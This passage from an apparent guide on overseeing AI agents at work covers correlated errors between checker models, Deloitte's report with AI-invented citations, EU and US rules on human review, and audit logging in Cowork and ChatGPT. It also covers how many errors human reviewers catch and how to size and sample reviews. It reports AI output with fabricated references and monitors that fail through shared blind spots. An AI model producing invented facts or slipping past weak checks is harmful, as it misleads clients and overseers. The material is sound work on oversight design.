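Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or 5 out of 1,000 false claims. In the worst case, the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, and 50 get through. Gorbett and colleagues used a method based on models' internal states and measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. With those correlations, about 29 out of 1,000 false claims would get past two models of the same family, and about 22 would get past two models of different families.

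Choosing a checker from another company therefore helps a little, but a more accurate checker can help more. If the second model came from the same family but accepted only 2.5% of false claims, the number would fall from 29 to about 19. In the actual tests, Gorbett and colleagues found no consistent benefit from mixing families. Mixing lowered the rate at which both models accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal states, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

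Adding more models has the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Because the models made similar mistakes, their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

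These tests used short questions and, in Kohli's case, models that are now old. Better models may not solve the problem, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors. It also found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

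Shared mistakes also occur in finance work. In one test, Poeltl and colleagues asked agents for the cash-flow movement in a company's share capital, which was 26.4 million. Seven agents instead reported the balance, 933.6 million. If a company had used one of these agents to check another, the two might have agreed on a figure about 35 times too large.

Asking about a claim and its opposite in separate requests can expose some errors that two models share. A checker that accepts both "Sales in the North rose" and "Sales in the North fell" must be wrong about one of them. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers, depending on the models and the data. It doesn't help when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

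The checker will be more independent if it starts from different evidence. A company can give it the original request, the ledger and the bank statement, and have it calculate the unexplained difference itself, instead of asking for its opinion of the finished reconciliation. Code can then compare its result with the first agent's. If one agent reports zero and the other $12,000, a person knows which figure to investigate.

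## Meeting legal and professional duties, and keeping records

Suppose the sales manager's quarterly review lists net sales as $570,000 instead of $470,000, and the review reaches a distributor. The distributor can hold the manager or the company accountable, but not the agent, which has no legal standing.

### Who answers for an agent's work

An employee who signs or sends a document answers to the employer for it. A lawyer or an accountant may also answer to a professional body. The employer answers to clients and regulators, as it does for work its staff do without AI.

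The software supplier usually accepts much less responsibility. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as published in 2025, the customer decides whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it before use. The terms also include a warning to check factual statements independently. The finance templates likewise leave verification to the bank.

OpenAI treats custom connectors as third-party services with their own terms, and has no control over what their developers store or for how long. If a developer loses sales data belonging to a company that uses its connector, the company has to seek any remedy under its contract with that developer.

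An administrator who enables an app in a healthcare workspace may have to select "I understand and accept these risks". OpenAI explains that accepting the risks doesn't change the customer's contract on health data or authorise the app to process patients' records.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job applications. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it.

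Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors and alerted the media. According to Fortune (2025), the errors included references to papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

The correspondence in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Urgent response requested* (2025) shows that a journalist sent the department a list of faulty references on August 22. Two were to books that didn't exist, as their supposed author confirmed, and the report cited one of them on five pages. Another reference was to a real article by Terry Carney, but with the wrong title. The journalist added that Deloitte had used the article to support a design principle, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

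Deloitte apologised and told the employment department that the errors were limited to poorly transcribed citations. On September 2, it wrote to the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department objected that Deloitte had never told it this. The department had agreed to AI tools only for analysing computer code.

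The code analysis went through a business case and an approval because it looked like the risky use, but the errors came from a job that sounded clerical. A company that approves AI project by project can miss such jobs, because the same project may include an approved use and several others that nobody thought to mention.

The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. A spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's value.

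On September 26, Deloitte sent a revised report that corrected the references and the summary of the court case. Its chief risk officer had directed the review of the document, and the firm maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. The firm also added a note on AI to the methodology. According to Deloitte's letter, the note covers the code analysis that the department had agreed to. The letter doesn't mention a similar note about the citations.

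In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised again in a letter from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, who accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By December, the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

The government also changed how it buys such work. Under a plan from November 2025, consultants on its main supplier panels must declare any planned use of AI when they quote for a job. The Oberon Review, an Australian newspaper, reports that new model clauses keep contractors fully responsible for their work whether or not they use generative AI. The Department of Finance added a section to its quotation templates for suppliers to state which AI systems they will use, how, and to what extent. A declaration would have given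 the purchasing department a reason to check the references before paying, though it wouldn't have corrected the footnotes.

### Rules that ask for a person's review

For most internal reports, including the quarterly sales review, no rule specifically requires a person to review AI output. General duties, such as keeping accurate accounts and not misleading customers, still apply. Specific rules begin to matter when an output affects someone's job, credit or rights, or when a professional has to sign it.

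#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules on human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. An agent that ranks sales reps so that the company can decide whom to dismiss probably falls under employment, but one that totals sales by region is not on the list. A company that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose may also take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the developer or seller of a system.

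The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
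- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for policing and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell workers before using such a system on them, and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

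Knowing about over-reliance does little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes of over-reliance, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. A reviewer who has to confirm 40 decisions in a morning may understand over-reliance and still have no time to check them.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many compliance guides from early 2026 still give the old deadline of August 2, 2026.

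Two other parts of the Act already apply. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since August 2026, under Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, but the Act doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be. The rule could cover a report like Deloitte's if a government in the EU published it.

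#### Data protection

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as refusing them a loan. Involving a human takes the decision outside this rule only if that human has real influence over it.

Under guidance from the EU's data-protection regulators, a review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. It can't be a token gesture. If an agent proposes 40 dismissals and a manager confirms them all in two minutes, each employee gets an average of three seconds of attention, which would be hard to defend as meaningful.

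Human review at the end of the process may also come too late to stop a decision from counting as automated. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision where the lender relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking of employees could count as the decision if managers nearly always follow it. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, so a company should check the current text.

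#### Law, audit and finance

Professional duties mostly predate AI agents and depend on who signs. Under Rule 11 in US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries into it. In 2023, a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 under this rule after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The American Bar Association's guidance in Formal Opinion 512 is that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task.

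Auditors of companies listed in the US must follow AS 1215, a documentation standard. Their files must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it found, and who did and reviewed the work. They must keep these files for seven years.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company to certify its periodic reports. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement. This requirement still applies to both officers if an agent prepared the bank reconciliation behind the accounts.

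| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When it would affect the sales review |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Adopted, but not yet applicable | If the company used it to judge individual staff |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Binding | If the company published it to inform the public on a matter of public interest |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | If it led to automatic decisions about people |
| Regulators' advice on Article 22 | Guidance | In the same cases |
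| Rule 11 | Binding in US federal courts | If a lawyer used its figures in a filing |
| Formal Opinion 512 | Guidance for US lawyers | In the same cases |
| AS 1215 | Binding on auditors of US-listed companies | If the auditors used it as evidence |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Binding on US-listed companies | If its figures went into the published accounts |

### Records that let an outsider reconstruct the work

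The auditors' standard is a good test for other companies too. If a distributor disputes the quarterly review in March, someone who had no part in the review should be able to work out how the company arrived at $470,000. That person would need the following records.

| Record | Example | What stays unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager's exact words and any attached files | Whether the agent answered the right question |
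| Plugin version | Sales review plugin, version 2.3 | Which definition of net sales applied |
| Model | Its full name and version | Whether other documents may have the same fault |
| Data queried | The query, the time it ran, and the result: 1,000 orders | Where the figure came from |
| Actions | Saved two drafts and sent one email | Who received the review |
| Approvals | The manager approved the email at 2:20 p.m. | Whether a person agreed to send it |
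| Reviewer | A finance analyst compared the total with the closed accounts | What anyone checked |
| Corrections | Changed $570,000 to $470,000 because the query had counted some orders twice | Why the draft and the final version differ |
| Final version | The file as sent, with its digital fingerprint | Which figures the distributor saw |

Running the request again cannot replace these records, because the model may choose different steps and the data in the warehouse will have changed. If customers returned $5,000 of goods after the review went out, the same query might give $465,000 in March. The company therefore needs to save the original result along with the query.

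The reviewer's entry should record what they checked, because a name alone is weak evidence of a review. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly notes that some companies offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight under the AI Act, but it recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, and where problems are escalated.

It also helps to record which parts of a document AI produced. If Deloitte had marked each reference that AI completed, it could have told the department on the first day which footnotes to check. Internal guidance at Australia's Department of Finance requires its own staff to disclose AI use when AI content significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*.

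### What Claude Cowork and ChatGPT record

AI products can supply many of these records automatically, but an administrator has to check which ones. When Anthropic first offered Cowork to companies in early 2026, its audit logs, data exports and Compliance API (for downloading records of employees' use) didn't capture Cowork activity. An employee could have used an agent to produce a reconciliation without leaving the company a central record of how it was done. Anthropic advised companies not to use Cowork for regulated work.

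Anthropic filled much of this gap that spring. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, Cowork now reports each tool call, the files it read or changed, the skills it used, and whether a person or the software approved each action. The approval record is useful in a dispute because software can approve an action that nobody saw. Companies on the Team and Enterprise plans can send these events to their own monitoring systems and match them to Compliance API records through a shared user ID.

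The company has to set up this export itself. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* includes it in the checklist to complete before the first pilot group starts, along with having one user finish a real task. An administrator can test the log by trying to reconstruct that task from the recorded events alone.

OpenAI's logs for ChatGPT apps have two entries for each exchange, one for the request and one for the response. In OpenAI's example, the request entry contains the time, the employee's email address, the app, the conversation's ID and the search, "List recent architecture decisions". The response entry lists the titles and links of two documents. Neither entry in the example includes the model, the plugin version or a reviewer, so a company would have to record those elsewhere.

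OpenAI aims to make nearly all events available within 30 minutes. Nobody can alter a log file after OpenAI writes it, but OpenAI keeps it for only 30 days. If the agent ran its queries for the quarterly review on October 5, the log would be gone after November 4. If a distributor complained on November 20, the company would have the log only if it had already downloaded a copy. The platform also can't fill in past events, so switching it on after a complaint wouldn't recover the record of those queries.

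OpenAI limits its Compliance Platform logs to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers, and what they record varies by app. OpenAI advises companies to confirm each app's coverage before relying on the logs for compliance. A company on the Business plan has to save the queries and results with the document instead.

Even a complete log of the agent's work leaves out most of the review, which happens outside the agent. If the analyst spots the double counting, looks up the closed accounts and corrects the figure by hand, the log won't include those steps. The evidence pack that comes with the document is a convenient place to record them, usually in two or three sentences.

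### How much to keep, and for how long

Ordinary logs are cheap to store. Suppose employees give agents 200 tasks a day, each with 20 tool calls, and each call takes up 50 kilobytes. The logs would grow by 200 megabytes a day, or 50 gigabytes over 250 working days, which costs a dollar or two a month to store in the cloud. Saving a full copy of the data behind each document takes far more space. If 20 of those tasks a day each used a 200-megabyte table, the copies would add a terabyte a year.

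Privacy is the more serious problem. A log that records exact inputs and results, as the NSA recommends, also contains salaries, customers' names and whatever else employees searched for. It can keep information the company has since deleted from the original system. An intruder who couldn't get into the HR database might find parts of it in the log. Employees may also object to a record of everything they asked, particularly if their managers can read it.

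The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and data-protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs where the two conflict. Keeping everything forever is therefore risky in the EU. But deleting every log after 30 days would leave a company unable to explain most documents that someone questions later.

A company can resolve much of this by keeping different records for different periods. It can keep the final version and its evidence pack for as long as the document matters, which for audit files means seven years. These take up little space and can leave out most personal details. It can delete the detailed logs sooner, for example after a year, unless a dispute or investigation has begun. For large tables, the company can save the query, the totals, the row count and a digital fingerprint of the data. The fingerprint can show later whether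 a copy matches the original, but it can't recreate a lost table, so it's worth keeping the rows behind any figures that go into the accounts.

The company should also limit who can see the logs. The security team may need to see every tool call, while the sales manager's boss needs only the evidence pack. If investigators have to open the detailed log, the company should record who opened it and why.

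## Deciding how much human review is enough

A record that an analyst reviewed the quarterly figures doesn't show how many mistakes the analyst would have caught. Yet Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the 86 deployed AI systems they studied relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Few people have measured how well such evaluation works. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in its field.

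### How many errors reviewers catch

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered the question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time.

Reviewers often miss errors. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) reports an experiment that closely resembles an office review. In it, 813 managers had 20 minutes to check five documents with built-in errors. Finance managers checked budgets, and human resources managers checked job descriptions. Managers who were told to think of the drafts as the work of an AI tool caught about 42% of the errors, and about three in ten of the problems they flagged weren't errors.

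The managers were also poor judges of their own reviews. When a second reviewer cost nothing, 98% asked for one. The researchers then paid managers who asked for help after missing more than half of the errors, and penalised those who asked without needing it. With these incentives, 45% asked, and their choice matched their performance only 58% of the time. So a company can't count on reviewers to know when they need help.

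People catch a much larger share of some kinds of error than of others. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, spending about 55 seconds on each, and every screen showed the rules for a correct figure.

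| Error | Share caught | A similar error in the sales review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | $740,000 instead of $470,000 |
| Figure from the wrong cell | About 77% | Second-quarter sales in the third-quarter column |
| Figure that breaks the definition | 31% | Sales before refunds, labelled "net sales" |

People did well when they only had to compare two numbers, but badly when they had to apply a definition. The 31% may be the more relevant figure, because agents seldom mistype a digit, and in the financial workbooks that Poeltl and colleagues examined, most errors by the better agents came from misread instructions and poor judgement. An analyst who uses the company's definition every day should do better than someone who learned the rules a few minutes earlier.

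Knowing the business doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch mistakes, though. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in eight AI-made analyses of a fictional television company's sales. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus. The participants caught no fault consistently, and nobody noticed some of the serious ones. They were especially likely to overlook omissions, such as when an analysis of sudden sales peaks left out the effect of holidays.

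In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten professionals noticed. The researchers then repeated the survey with new participants and laid out the AI's method in separate steps, and eight of nine noticed. When they also listed two alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed. These groups are tiny, but the result suggests that a reviewer needs a short account of what the agent did more than a list of alternative methods.

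Reviewers are much better at spotting faulty work when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and some had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general tests that couldn't have revealed it, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

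The same thing could happen with the sales manager's report. If an automatic test shows that the query counted some orders twice, the analyst knows where to look. But if the report arrives with every test marked as passed, the analyst may check it less carefully than if it came with no test results.

### Who catches more

Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

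Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether it matters that a mistake seems to come from an AI. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Each of the five answers was already labeled right or wrong, so the teachers only had to count the right ones. In one version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8.

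Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the grade of 5 gave grades that were off by 1.4 points on average. Those who thought it came from an AI were off by about 0.3 points more, an increase of 22%. When the student deserved only a 2, the source made no significant difference. Teachers who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to the AI. A company might well choose similar people to oversee its agents.

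People sceptical of AI were better reviewers in the emissions experiment. They missed fewer errors than people who liked AI, although they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Reviewers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right value for each one they rejected, so a company should let them flag a problem with one click and leave the correction for later.

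Some companies now present their agents as colleagues and put them on the organisation chart. Wiles and colleagues told some managers that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee. This had no significant effect on average. Among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the chart, however, it lowered review accuracy scores by about 16%, and they assigned more of the responsibility for the documents to the AI. BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, but omits that the effect was limited to this subgroup. A subgroup finding is weak evidence about companies in general, but it takes little effort to name a person who answers for each agent's work.

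Time pressure and the effort of checking also affect how carefully people review. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), found that people engage more with the work when checking takes less effort or the stakes are higher. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Linking each figure to its source rows will therefore probably improve review more than another reminder to be careful.

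### What a review is worth

A company can estimate how much to spend on reviewing a document from three numbers:

```
value of a review = p × s × L

p = chance that the document contains a serious error
s = chance that the reviewer finds it
L = loss if nobody finds it
```

Suppose 2% of the agent's reports contain a serious error, a reviewer finds 60% of those errors, and each one that gets through costs $5,000. Reviewing a report is worth up to 0.02 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $60. An analyst who costs $80 an hour could spend 45 minutes on the review before it cost more than it saved. If the analyst found only 42% of the errors, as the managers did, the review would be worth up to $42, or about half an hour of the analyst's time. These are upper limits because finding an error doesn't always prevent the whole loss, and reviewers also spend time on false alarms.

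The best amount to spend on a review differs from the most a company should pay for it. The table below uses invented figures for the share of errors found, but they reflect how reviewers usually find the easiest errors in the first few minutes.

| Length of review | Share found | Cost | Net gain if L = $5,000 | Net gain if L = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40% | $20 | $20 | $380 |
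| 45 minutes | 60% | $60 | $0 | $540 |
| 90 minutes | 70% | $120 | −$50 | $580 |

For the cheaper report, a quick check of the most important points is best. For the more expensive one, the last 45 minutes of review find only another 10% of the errors, but that still saves more than it costs.

The formula leaves out several things, including rare disasters. If one report in 10,000 causes a loss of $10 million, that adds an average of $1,000 per report, ten times as much as ordinary errors do. A company that has produced 500 reports without a disaster can't tell whether it faces this risk. Even a low average loss isn't reassuring if a single loss would bankrupt the company.

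The formula also leaves out what the company learns from review. When a reviewer finds that an agent counted orders twice, someone can add a test to the skill to catch the same error in later reports. Finding an error early is worth even more when it would repeat across documents. If a bad edit to a skill would spoil 30 pitchbooks at a cost of $5,000 each, a banker who spots it in the first one can save $150,000. But a banker who misses it there will probably miss it in the other 29 for the same reason.

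Finally, p and s affect each other. "Our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error," an interviewee says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. Someone who checks reports every day and never finds anything wrong stops paying attention. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, and bored reviewers then find 30% of the errors instead of 60%. Errors fall by three-quarters, but the value of a review falls by seven-eighths, from $60 to $7.50.

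### Testing the reviewers

Few companies know their value of s. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a co-author of the teacher experiment says that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors among the documents that reviewers see. This lets the company measure s and gives reviewers errors to find.

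For example, an administrator could plant 20 errors over a month, each in a copy of a different report, and withdraw the copies before anyone uses them. If reviewers find 12, then s is about 60%. With only 20 errors, the true value could be from about 36% to 81%, but combining several months' results would narrow that range. The errors should include wrong definitions and missing items as well as wrong digits, because a reviewer may be good at spotting one kind but miss another.

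This result also helps to estimate p. If reviewers find serious errors in 1.2% of the agent's real reports, and they catch 60% of such errors, then the true rate is about 1.2% ÷ 0.60 = 2%. A company that used the uncorrected 1.2% would underestimate how often its agent makes serious errors.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than you might expect, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. Two people who each found 60% of the errors would together find 84% only if their misses were independent. AI checkers have a similar weakness. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

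### What a sample can show

When an agent produces hundreds of similar documents, people can review some of them and use the results to judge the rest. If each document independently has a chance p of containing an error, and a reviewer catches it with chance s, then the chance of finding at least one error in n documents is:

```
1 − (1 − ps)^n
```

If 2% of documents contain errors (p = 2%) and reviewers catch every one, each check has a 98% chance of finding nothing. After 149 checks, the chance of having found no errors is 0.98^149, or just under 5%. Real reviewers miss some errors, so they need a larger sample. The table shows how many documents they must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

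| Share of errors the reviewer catches | If 2% of documents have an error | If 20% have an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 14 |
| 60% | 249 | 24 |
| 42% | 356 | 35 |
| 31% | 482 | 47 |

Checking a sample of reports is a good way to detect a process that has gone badly wrong. If a new version of a plugin puts an error in one report in five, reviewers who catch 60% of errors will probably discover the problem within the first 24 reports they check.

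Reviewing a random sample is much less useful for showing that the unreviewed documents are right. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, and 20 of them (2%) contain a serious error. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors check 249 reports chosen at random. On average, those reports contain five of the errors, of which the reviewers find three and miss two. The other 15 are in the 751 reports that nobody opened, so correcting the three leaves 17 reports wrong.

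Even if a sample has no errors, the remaining reports may have some. If reviewers find none in 249 reports, the error rate is probably below 2%, but a rate just under 2% would still leave about 15 bad reports among those nobody reviewed. If the company can't accept that, it needs to check every report for the error, preferably with code.

The formula also assumes that errors are scattered at random, but one outdated exchange rate may spoil every report for Japan and no others. A random sample of 50 reports could easily miss Japan if only 1% of reports cover it. The company should review some reports from each region, template and data source, and someone other than the agent should choose them.

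### Matching the review to the document

To decide how much review a document needs, it helps to ask how much harm an error would do, whether the company could undo it, whether the agent has done this job many times before, and whether a reviewer could tell if the result is right.

| Level of review | Harm from an error | Can the company undo it? | How familiar is the job? | How easy is it to check? | Example |
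|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Small | Yes, at the next update | The same every day | Code can check every figure | A daily dashboard of orders shipped |
| Sampling | Small per document, but it adds up | Yes, with a correction | Many documents from one template | A person can check one quickly | 500 monthly summaries for sales reps |
| Full review | Serious | Only partly, once readers have acted on it | Some new choices each time | A person can trace the main figures | The quarterly review for a distributor |
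| Independent rework | Severe | Rarely | Unusual | Reading it doesn't show whether it is right | The valuation behind an offer to buy a company |

Each level should include the automated tests from the levels above it in the table. When the answers point to different levels, the company should normally choose the stricter one. A two-line instruction to pay a supplier is familiar and easy to read, but if it contains the wrong bank details, the money may be gone within minutes. Where a law or professional standard requires human review, that requirement is the minimum.

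Independent rework means someone calculates the important figures from the original data before seeing the agent's answer. Many of the teachers who saw a 5 stayed too close to it, even though the correct answers were marked on the page. A banker who already knows that the agent valued a company at $500 million may be drawn to that number in the same way. The banker can test the number the offer depends on by choosing the peers and calculating the valuation again, without rebuilding the whole pitchbook.

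The level should change when the evidence behind it does. A company should raise it for a while after any of these:

- a new model, or a new version of a plugin or skill;
- a new data source, or a change to the tables behind an old one;
- a new use, such as sending an internal report to a customer;
- an error of a kind that the existing tests can't detect;
- a new reviewer whose results the company hasn't measured.

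A new model may need a different amount of review than the one it replaces, even if their accuracy is nearly the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For a company with 1,000 documents a month, the difference would be 96 reviews a month.

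After a change, a company could fully review the next 24 reports, then return to sampling if all of them are correct. It should also keep checking a small sample when nobody has announced a change, because an agent's instructions can stop matching the data without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's did.

A company can lower the level of human review after a long run of good results from reviewers it has tested with planted errors. A new automated test can also justify less review, but only for the errors it detects. A lack of complaints is not a good reason, because readers have no reason to complain about a wrong figure that looks plausible.

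### Whether a person should review everything

Some companies will want a simpler rule, under which a person reviews every document before anyone uses it. The best argument for this is that people are bad at guessing which jobs are risky, and a universal rule doesn't require them to guess. Deloitte, for example, got approval to use AI for analysing code, then got into trouble over footnotes.

Medicine provides some evidence that review can work well. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, human checking reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant invented details. Cardiologists usually caught these, and cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall.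 Errors in both cases were common enough to keep reviewers alert, but an agent that makes a serious mistake in one report out of 50 gives its reviewers less reason to look closely.

Review also takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. That is manageable for a doctor who has just seen the patient, but the time adds up in an office. If employees give agents 200 tasks a day and each resulting document needs a 15-minute review, the company needs 50 hours of review a day, or more than six full-time reviewers. With only two, each document would get less than five minutes. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers had four minutes per document and missed more than half of the errors.

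A hurried signature can be worse than none, because later readers assume that someone has checked the figures. The distributor who sees "Reviewed by Finance" is less likely to question an incorrect total of $570,000. The company has also paid for the review and lost some of the time that the agent saved.

Programmers have adopted AI agents the most, and they seem to be reviewing code less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code changes in public AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024. Comments on other changes also fell, to 46% of the earlier level, so AI-written code can't fully explain the decline. Reviewers may have too much to read, and they haven't necessarily become more trusting. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*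 (2026), 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones.

Having an AI write a review for the human reviewer doesn't necessarily help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given such reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection altogether. That position is harder to defend for office documents, because no test can settle a choice such as which peers to use in a valuation, whereas a program can run thousands of tests on new code.

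Reviewing every document makes sense when a company has just started using an agent, or when the agent produces only a few documents a week. Once there are hundreds a day, it is better to review the important ones properly and label the rest "Automated tests passed; not reviewed by a person", because a sales rep learns more from that label than from the signature of someone who spent 30 seconds on the review.

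Good reviewers may also become harder to find. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who stop doing a job gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues complained that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The problem may be worse for newcomers, who might never acquire those skills. There is still little direct evidence on how quickly accountants or analysts lose their skills when agents take over the routine work.

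Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting how long people spend on review, rotating them between tasks, and making sure they keep practising the work itself. Independent rework is a good way to get that practice. Once a month, a junior accountant could reconcile an account from the ledger and the bank statement, and open the agent's version only after finishing. If the two versions disagree, a senior colleague can go through the difference with the junior and find out which one is wrong.
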